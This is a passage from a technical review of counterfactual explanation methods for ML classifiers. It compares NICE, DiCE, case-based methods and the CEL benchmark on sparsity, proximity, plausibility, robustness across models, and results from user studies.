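The sparsity version of NICE changed the fewest features, and the proximity version had the best or joint-best distance rank. Average ranks must differ by more than 0.151 to be significantly different, so the small gap in distance rank between these two versions for the neural network could be due to chance.

NICE leads partly because it found a counterfactual for every query. Keane and Smyth's method never changes more than two features, yet its sparsity rank is only 4.39 for the neural network because it failed on 37% of the queries. Tied methods share the better rank, so a method that fails doesn't always rank tenth. If failures ranked 8.5 on average, Keane and Smyth's method would average about 1.9 on the queries it solved and SEDC about 1.7, both much closer to NICE's 1.42 than their overall ranks are. A bank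 that must explain every refusal should still count failures heavily, though it may care more about the quality of the successes if it can fall back on another method.

SEDC's failures are predictable. With two classes, it always finds a counterfactual if the model assigns the target class to the row of means and most common values. Someone who only needs explanations for reaching that class can use it safely.

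DiCE took over half an hour per explanation for the random forest, while every version of NICE averaged about two seconds or less. But NICE slows down as the number of features grows. Its slowest version averaged 17.4 seconds on the largest dataset, which has 168 features, so Belgian customs would probably need a simpler version for a table of that size.

The plausibility ranks depend heavily on the measure. For the random forest, the plausibility version of NICE ranks about the same as the unaltered neighbour by autoencoder error (2.88 against 2.91). By distance to the five nearest cases, the unaltered neighbour ranks well ahead (1.77 against 2.54), as expected from that measure's bias. DiCE ranks last by the five-nearest-cases distance but fourth by IM1. Ranks from different plausibility measures correlated at only 0.45 to 0.75, while ranks from different distance measures correlated above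 0.90.

### Sparse changes and a second model

Sparse counterfactuals were usually also close to the query, so the main trade-off was between these two properties and plausibility. Brughmans and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a 52-year-old saleswoman from the Adult data who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. The model predicts that she earns less than $50,000. The sparsity and proximity versions of NICE change only her capital gains, to $5,178. The plausibility version also changes her age to 54. The unaltered neighbour is 54 too, but works 50 hours a week.

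The researchers also tested whether each counterfactual for one model was valid for the other, which they had trained on the same data.

| Method | Made for the neural network, valid for the forest | Made for the forest, valid for the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| NICE, unaltered neighbour | 94.3% | 80.9% |
| What-If Tool | 85.6% | 78.7% |
| NICE, plausibility | 81.3% | 69.6% |
| NICE, proximity | 68.7% | 62.8% |
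| NICE, sparsity | 68.3% | 64.4% |
| DiCE | 54.9% | 76.0% |
| GeCo | 47.6% | 42.2% |
| SEDC | 45.6% | 50.3% |
| Prototype method | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Keane and Smyth | 43.4% | 40.4% |

If a bank replaces the neural network with the forest, it may reject almost one in three applicants who followed the sparsest advice from NICE. For advice based on unaltered neighbours, the risk is about one in 18. NICE stops copying as soon as the first model's decision changes, so its sparse counterfactuals tend to lie near that model's boundary, and the second model's boundary may be in a slightly different place.

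The 94.3% probably overstates how often real cases stay valid when the model changes. An unaltered neighbour comes from the data that both models learned from, and NICE requires its recorded outcome to be the target class. Random forests usually fit their training cases very closely, so the forest had often already learned to assign that row to the target class. This would also explain why the What-If Tool, which doesn't check the recorded outcome, did less well. A stricter test would train the second model on new customers.

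These percentages must leave out the queries for which a method found no explanation, because DiCE's 76.0% is higher than its coverage of 63.3% for the forest. Keane and Smyth's method therefore did even worse than the table suggests. It explained 62.7% of the neural network's decisions, and 43.4% of those explanations worked for the forest, which is about 27% of all queries.

### Why coverage fell from 94% to 63% and 48%

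Keane and Smyth reported an average coverage of just under 94% for the same method. They tested it on five datasets, all with at least some pairs of cases that differed in no more than two features, within a tolerance of 1–2%. Several of Brughmans and colleagues' 40 datasets have 57 to 168 features, and may have almost no such pairs. The method can't explain anything without stored pairs. If it explained 94% of the queries on two-thirds of the datasets and none on the rest, its average coverage would be about 63%. The actual results probably varied more between datasets, but a shortage of pairs could easily account for a gap of this size.

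Success was also easier in the original test because it accepted any change of class. All of Brughmans and colleagues' datasets have two classes, so a counterfactual could reach only one other class.

Coverage also depends on the model. On the same 40 datasets, it was 14 percentage points lower for the forest than for the neural network. The other methods with incomplete coverage also did worse on the forest, so the drop isn't specific to stored pairs. Details of the code may have contributed too, since a version that requires exact matches would find far fewer pairs than one with a tolerance.

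Neither paper changes these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. But the lower figures don't seem to come from an error in reimplementing the method, because Smyth and Keane's own later tests also imply that a single pair covers only about half of the queries. Coverage on a new dataset will probably be closer to half than to 94%.

### CEL and its case-based method

The most recent broad comparison is CEL, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 for classification and five for predicting numbers. Ten of the methods explain individual decisions, and the other four look for changes that work for whole groups or for everyone. These four solve a harder problem, and one of them, AReS, found changes that worked for only 17% of the people in the Adult data.

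CEL specifies much of the test setup that earlier studies left open. The researchers scale numerical features from 0 to 1, split each dataset into five parts, and use each part once for testing. They train the density model on the classifier's predicted classes, so the density measure reflects what the classifier treats as the target class. For datasets with more than two classes, they choose one pair of classes so that every method has to reach the same target.

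The main results cover seven methods on seven classification datasets, averaged over logistic regression and a neural network. Most methods had perfect validity. CADEX, a gradient method that limits which features can change, produced the closest counterfactuals, and DiCE changed the fewest features. Counterfactuals from PPCEF and from CCHVAE, which searches the codes of a variational autoencoder, had high log-density. The prototype method was the slowest, averaging 474 seconds compared with 12 for CCHVAE. Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best at everything.

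The main comparison includes no tree ensembles, the models for which gradient-free methods matter most, so its results apply less widely. The plausibility measure is the log-density from a normalizing flow, and PPCEF uses the same kind of flow to find its counterfactuals. Two of CEL's four authors also helped design PPCEF. A measure that no competing method optimises would be more convincing, though these overlaps don't make PPCEF's results wrong.

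SACE is the only case-based method in CEL. Furman and colleagues cite Keane and Smyth's paper for it but don't describe how it works. They report that its counterfactuals were much farther from the queries than those of the other methods, and that it had the strongest fit to the data.

In an earlier test by the same research group, Wielopolski and colleagues included a case-based method called CBCE and cited the same paper. They scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so changing two features could produce a total distance of at most 2. CBCE's average distance was 2.55 on audit records, 3.38 on wine and 16.28 on handwritten digits. On the digits, it must have changed more than 16 of the 64 features on average. CBCE therefore can't have followed Keane and Smyth's limit of two features, and its results look more like what a method would produce by returning real cases whole or nearly whole.

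SACE is probably the same method under another name, since it also produces distant but realistic counterfactuals and isn't among the methods that change the fewest features. If so, CEL tests something closer to the What-If Tool than to Keane and Smyth's method. Its results would then confirm that real neighbours are plausible but distant, but provide little evidence about reusing stored pairs.

CEL also leaves out most of the case-based methods in the NICE benchmark and several others, including FACE, DisCERN and MCCE. It has no plain nearest unlike neighbour method under that name. CEL's density models include one called NICE, but it is an early normalizing flow unrelated to Brughmans and colleagues' algorithm. CEL therefore can't show whether PPCEF gives better counterfactuals than NICE, or whether either is worth the extra effort over MCCE.

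### When several models fit equally well

Many models can fit the same data about equally well and still disagree about individual people. The test with a second model is a small example of this problem, which researchers call model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. They call the set of near-equally good models a Rashomon set.

*Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals on seven classifiers, including a neural network, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model. On the HELOC dataset, the classifiers were about 70% to 72% accurate. Validity in this test is the average share of the seven classifiers that put a counterfactual in the target class.

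Their full-space method, DensityFlow, moves the query towards regions where cases of the target class are common. To estimate density, it trains a network to recognise each real class and an extra class of uniform random noise. If zₜ and z₀ are the network's raw scores for the target class and for noise, then for an ideally trained network

zₜ(x′) − z₀(x′) = log p(x′ | t) + constant

The noise is equally dense everywhere, so the difference in scores depends only on how dense the target class is at x′.

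The argument for seeking dense regions is that models tend to agree where they have seen many examples. Let μ be the average score that the models give a counterfactual for the target class, σ² the variance of those scores and c the threshold for acceptance. If μ is above c, then

share of models that accept ≥ 1 − σ² / (σ² + (μ − c)²)

With μ = 0.7, c = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula guarantees only 50%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the guarantee to 80%, and so does keeping it at 0.2 and raising μ to 0.9. A larger safety margin can therefore help as much as closer agreement. Tan and colleagues assume without proof that disagreement falls as density rises. They found that this relationship was clear on the Adult data but less regular on HELOC.

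| Dataset | DensityFlow | Without the density term | Without adjustment to the seven models | Best of four other robust methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.1% | 81.5% | 76.7% | 75.2% |
| COMPAS (recidivism) | 72.9% | 64.2% | 69.8% | 61.0% |
| HELOC | 75.7% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 76.5% |
| Blood donation | 66.2% | 49.5% | 53.1% | 50.9% |

The density term helped on all four datasets, by 4 to 17 percentage points. However, DensityFlow normally adjusts to the outputs of the same seven models that are later used to test it. The results without this adjustment better indicate how its counterfactuals would fare with a model the bank hasn't built yet, and they show a much smaller lead over the other methods. Even with the adjustment, about a third of the models' decisions on the blood-donation counterfactuals were refusals. Tan and colleagues didn't include a case-based method, so a bank can't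 tell whether DensityFlow's counterfactuals are more robust than a real neighbour.

*ElliCE* (2026) aims to guarantee validity across models rather than achieve a high average. It approximates the Rashomon set by an ellipsoid around the trained model and looks for a counterfactual that is valid for every model inside. How well the guarantee holds for the Rashomon set itself depends on how closely the ellipsoid matches it. The ellipsoid describes variations of one type of model, so the guarantee wouldn't cover an applicant whose bank switches from a neural network to a random forest.

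In both approaches the counterfactual has to become safer, which usually means asking more of the applicant. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), from November, shifts some of the burden to the bank, which trains k models and then deploys one that honours the advice it gave. If a random model would honour the advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of the k does is

p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

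For p = 0.683, the rate for NICE's sparsest counterfactuals, two models would raise the chance to 90% and three to 97% if the models are independent draws. Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so the real gain could be smaller. The theorem also applies to only one applicant's counterfactual. A bank that has advised thousands of people has to deploy one model for all of them, and that model may approve one person who followed the bank's advice but reject another who also followed it.

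## What studies with people show

According to *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), only 7% of papers on counterfactuals compare methods in a study with users. Some user studies test performance, such as how well people predict a model's decisions after seeing explanations, while others ask people to choose between counterfactuals or rate them.

People's ratings of their own understanding don't always match their performance. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes an earlier study of an app that advised on insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the app's decision with the alternative reported a better understanding than people who saw no explanation, but they predicted its decisions no more accurately. Examples that drew the contrast didn't improve predictions either, and people tended to follow the app's advice even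 when it was wrong.

### Learning from real cases

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) is one of the few studies to directly compare counterfactuals taken from real cases with those found by searching the whole feature space. In an online game, players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants. The pack grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one. Players didn't know the rule, which was that more leaves of plant 2 helped, but only together with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four of plant 5. After every second round, they saw a better diet for each of their last two choices. One group saw the closest diet that would have worked better, whether or not it was in the model's training data. The other group saw only diets that appeared in the training data.

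Kuhl and colleagues expected the real rows to help more. They recruited 100 people and excluded 26 who failed quality checks, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the real-row group. The closest group did better, but the gap was significant only in the last two of the 12 rounds, when its packs were larger by 0.69 and 1.10 standard deviations. Both groups took about the same time to decide and gave the explanations similar helpfulness ratings. When asked which plants mattered, the real-row group got 3.2 of the five right on average and the closest group got 2.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The closest group may therefore have found better diets without understanding the rule any better.

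The result needs to be replicated with more people, partly because the researchers excluded 10 of the 50 people in the closest group and 16 of the 50 in the other. The game was also a poor test of the advantages of real rows. The researchers sampled the training data from a set that contained every possible diet equally often, so a diet in the training data was no more natural than any other. Using only those rows made the counterfactuals more distant without making them more realistic. In loan records, by contrast, income and profession are related, and applicants have some idea of which combinations are normal. The players also saw whole rows, so the experiment doesn't test methods like NICE that copy only a few values.

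*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Goyal and colleagues tested their method, which copies regions from a second image, on 26 people. Accuracy was 77.8% with the counterfactual regions, 74.3% with regions that highlighted important features, and 71.1% without an explanation. The differences between the counterfactual group and the other two were not statistically significant, and Delaney and colleagues estimate that such a study needs more than 100 people.

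### Categories and numbers

Warren, Keane and Byrne tested whether people learn more from some kinds of feature than from others. Their 127 participants used an app that predicted whether a drinker was over the legal limit for driving. In the training phase, each person judged 40 drinkers and saw the correct answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group also saw a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A third group saw only the correct answer. In the test phase, everyone judged 40 new drinkers without answers or explanations. The accuracy figures below cover both phases, and the ratings are total scores, where higher is better.

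| Group | People | Correct predictions | Satisfaction rating | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was significantly more accurate than the outcome-only group, but by less than five percentage points, and its lead over the causal group could be due to chance. People were significantly less satisfied with causal explanations than with counterfactuals and trusted them less, but neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of people who saw no explanation.

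Between training and test, accuracy rose for gender and for whether the drinker had eaten, but not for weight, duration or units. This pattern didn't differ significantly between the three groups, so there is no sign that the counterfactuals caused it. The number of possible values may matter more than whether a feature is categorical. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each, while the drinkers had 36 different weights and 60 different durations. If so, a categorical feature with dozens of values, such as profession, might be as hard to learn about as a numeric one. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, report that in later experiments with over 330 people, counterfactuals with only categorical changes were easier to interpret than those that mixed categorical and numeric changes.

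Most datasets contain few good pairs of real cases with categorical differences. Warren, Barry Smyth and colleagues therefore turn numerical differences into categories in their paper on "better" counterfactuals. They first build candidates from 20 stored pairs, then describe the changes in one of two ways.

The global version splits each numerical feature at its median. The median weight in the researchers' alcohol data is 94 kg, so a change from 90 kg to 100 kg becomes a change from "low" to "high", but a change from 100 kg to 115 kg disappears because both weights are "high". When the researchers required every change to remain after this step, average coverage was only about 39%. When they required just one to remain, coverage rose to about 80%, but the other changes could then stay numerical.

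The local version describes the new value only as "higher" or "lower" than the query's, so no change disappears. It ranks candidates first by how few changes they have and then by how common the directions of those changes are. If 15 of 20 candidates have a higher weight and five have a lower one, an increase in weight scores 0.75, and a candidate's score is the average over its changed features. Its counterfactuals were slightly farther from the query than those from a version that picked the closest candidate, with a relative distance of 0.99 instead of 0.93.

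Warren and colleagues didn't test this method on people. The earlier experiment found an advantage for features that have only two values, and relabelling a number may not have the same effect. A drinker who learns that a higher weight would have put him under the limit still doesn't know how much higher. A refused loan applicant has the same problem with "a higher income", so the researchers suggest adding the original figures for people who need them. Leaving the figures out, however, avoids revealing the donor's exact values.

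### What people draw for themselves

Delaney and colleagues collected counterfactuals that people made themselves. They trained a neural network on handwritten digits and selected 50 of the 107 test images that it mislabelled. For each image, 42 computer science students saw the network's answer and the correct one, then edited the image to help the network label it correctly. They could draw, erase or start again. Half had instructions to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot, five students did the same with 30 doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas.

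The researchers ran four full-space methods on the same images: Wachter's method, the Contrastive Explanation Method, the prototype method and REVISE. They averaged the students' versions of each image and compared the result with each method's counterfactual. On the digits, the students' edits were significantly larger than those of every method except REVISE. Even the students trying to change as little as possible made larger edits than the methods that minimize change.

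To compare the results with typical members of the correct class, the researchers chose prototypes, a few real images that together represent a class well. They measured similarity by whether two images would push the network's weights in the same direction during training:

similarity(a, b) = (gₐ · g_b) / (|gₐ| · |g_b|)

Here gₐ and g_b are the gradients of the network's loss for the two images. On both datasets, the students' versions were more similar to the prototypes than any method's. For example, the network misclassified one helicopter as a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while three of the methods changed a few pixels and REVISE found no counterfactual.

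Other measures mostly agreed, as these results for the digits show:

| Source | Network's confidence in the correct class (higher is better) | IM1 (lower is better) | Outlier score (higher is more normal) | Usefulness as training data (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Wachter | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Contrastive Explanation Method | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
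| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the 50 counterfactuals, as a percentage of its accuracy when trained on 50 prototypes. The students' counterfactuals were clearly the best on confidence but only narrowly the best on IM1 and as training data, and two methods had better outlier scores.

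Averaging the students' images can't explain why their edits were so large, because the average image is never farther from the original than the individual images are on average. Averaging may explain some of the resemblance to prototypes, since it smooths out individual quirks. The task itself encouraged large edits. Small changes are hard to draw with a pen, and the students apparently couldn't test an edit on the network, so it made sense to draw an unmistakable 5. They were also correcting an image of a 5 that the network had misread, whereas a refused loan applicant usually isn't a qualified one whom the model has misjudged.

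The results are therefore hard to apply to tabular data. Almost everyone knows what a 5 looks like, but few people could picture a typical approved applicant. The results also don't imply that people want a counterfactual to change many features. Adding rotor blades changes many pixels but is a single meaningful change, perhaps more like one clear change in income than small changes in ten features. And because none of the four methods copies values from a donor, we can't tell from the study whether people would find a donor's values more natural.

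### What people choose

Choudhury and colleagues studied preferences directly in a pilot. Twenty people read about 20 refused loan applications and chose between two ways to get each one approved. One option always had the shorter ordinary distance, and the other had the shorter distance after the researchers weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. People chose the option with the shorter ordinary distance 64% of the time and the sparser option about 69% of the time. The 64% shows that the researchers' guesses about difficulty predicted people's choices worse than no weights at all. It isn't a general success rate for proximity, because the researchers picked only pairs on which the two distances disagreed.

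The participants disagreed about which changes were hard, so the main study gave each person their own weights:

weighted distance(x, x′) = Σᵢ wᵢ · |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

In the earlier loan example, three more years in the job were a smaller change than a $16,000 raise (0.075 against 0.160). An applicant who finds waiting hard might give it a weight of 3 and the raise a weight of 1. The three years then count as 0.225, and the raise becomes the better advice.

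Forty-one people completed two interviews of about an hour each. In the first, they chose between pairs of options in 25 scenarios, and a statistical model estimated their weights from these choices. In the second, they chose between an option with a shorter ordinary distance and one with a shorter personal distance in 15 new scenarios. They chose the one with the shorter personal distance 80% of the time.

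They also had limits on how much they would change. One person couldn't realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. None of the three donors in the loan example would help someone like that, because even the nearest earns 50% more than the applicant. Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and weights into a model that first removes unacceptable options and then picks the one with the shortest personal distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84%), but these choices came from the same study that inspired the model.

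In another test, people chose round figures such as $5,500 about as often as exact ones such as $5,257.29. People therefore don't seem to mind untidy but possible values, which slightly weakens the case for using only recorded values. The test didn't include impossible values such as 2.32 bedrooms. The applicants were also artificial, with each feature drawn independently, so the study can't show whether people prefer realistic combinations.

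### What people rate

Warren, Keane and Byrne cite a study in which people rated counterfactuals from an explanation method as more realistic and typical than rows made of values drawn at random from the training data. Every value in the random rows was real, so people were presumably responding to how the values were combined.

Showing complete real cases doesn't always help either. Delaney and colleagues describe a study in which 1,150 people drew objects such as avocados for a program to recognise. When the program failed, seeing other people's drawings of the same object improved participants' ratings of how well they understood it, but seeing similar drawings of other objects, such as pears, did not. The drawings of other objects are closer to nearest unlike neighbours, but people could see drawings from several classes at once, which may have confused them.

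People's ratings don't clearly support limiting counterfactuals to two changed features. The "better" counterfactuals paper reports that people preferred two or three changes, while *Features of Explainability* gives three or four for what appears to be the same study. Choudhury and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues in which people's willingness to accept a suggestion didn't correlate with its sparsity or proximity.

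In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people satisfied with counterfactual explanations. They analysed 196 people's ratings of 30 counterfactuals, some of which researchers had edited to vary their quality. One told a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education that she needed a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. People rated their overall satisfaction and seven other qualities. Together, the seven ratings explained about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. The strongest predictors were feasibility and trust (the belief that the changes would bring about the outcome). With the other ratings held constant, one more point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness, the next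 strongest predictor.

People who were satisfied with an explanation tended to find it neither too simple nor too complex, which doesn't suggest that fewer changes are always better. But the same people supplied all the ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it highly on everything. Domnich and colleagues found that ratings of most of the qualities rose and fell together. They suggest that a system could earn trust by pointing to similar past successes. A donor case could be used this way, but they didn't compare explanations with and without one.

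Liedeker and colleagues tested whether computed metrics can stand in for such ratings. In their study, 167 people rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each person rated 12, answering five questions about accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the answers into an overall score and compared the ratings with seven metrics. Besides sparsity, proximity and closeness to the training data, these were:

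- diversity, here meaning how unrelated the changed features are
- the oracle score, which is high when a second model also favours the target class
- the trust score, which compares the distance to real cases of the predicted class with the distance to those of other classes
- completeness, the share of the most important features' influence that the changes cover

| Dataset | Counterfactuals | Main correlations with ratings |
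|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | Sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity: −0.38 to −0.64 |
| Obesity | 30 | Diversity, trust score and completeness: 0.37 to 0.52 |
| Heart disease | 25 | None significant |
| All three | 85 | Trust score: 0.31 with the overall score; all other metrics below 0.1 in size |

Even the trust score accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the overall score, and the direction of the correlation is uncertain. On the printed scale, 1 means "Definitely Yes" and 4 means "Definitely No", but Liedeker and colleagues interpret the correlations as if higher ratings were better, without mentioning that they reversed the scale. If they didn't, people liked larger changes to the mushrooms and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. Understandability had the lowest average of the five questions, 1.87, which would be more natural if low ratings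 were good.

Combining metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of statistical model. Four kinds did worse, on average, than guessing the mean rating, and the fifth often failed to produce a result. In their detailed example, satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, the most successful combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. But the study had only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset and may have missed weaker ones.

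All 85 counterfactuals came from the prototype-guided method, so the study tests the metrics but doesn't compare case-based with full-space generation. Using one method probably also made the counterfactuals more alike, which would weaken the correlations. A set that included unaltered neighbours, NICE's mixtures and the results of a free search would vary more in distance and realism.
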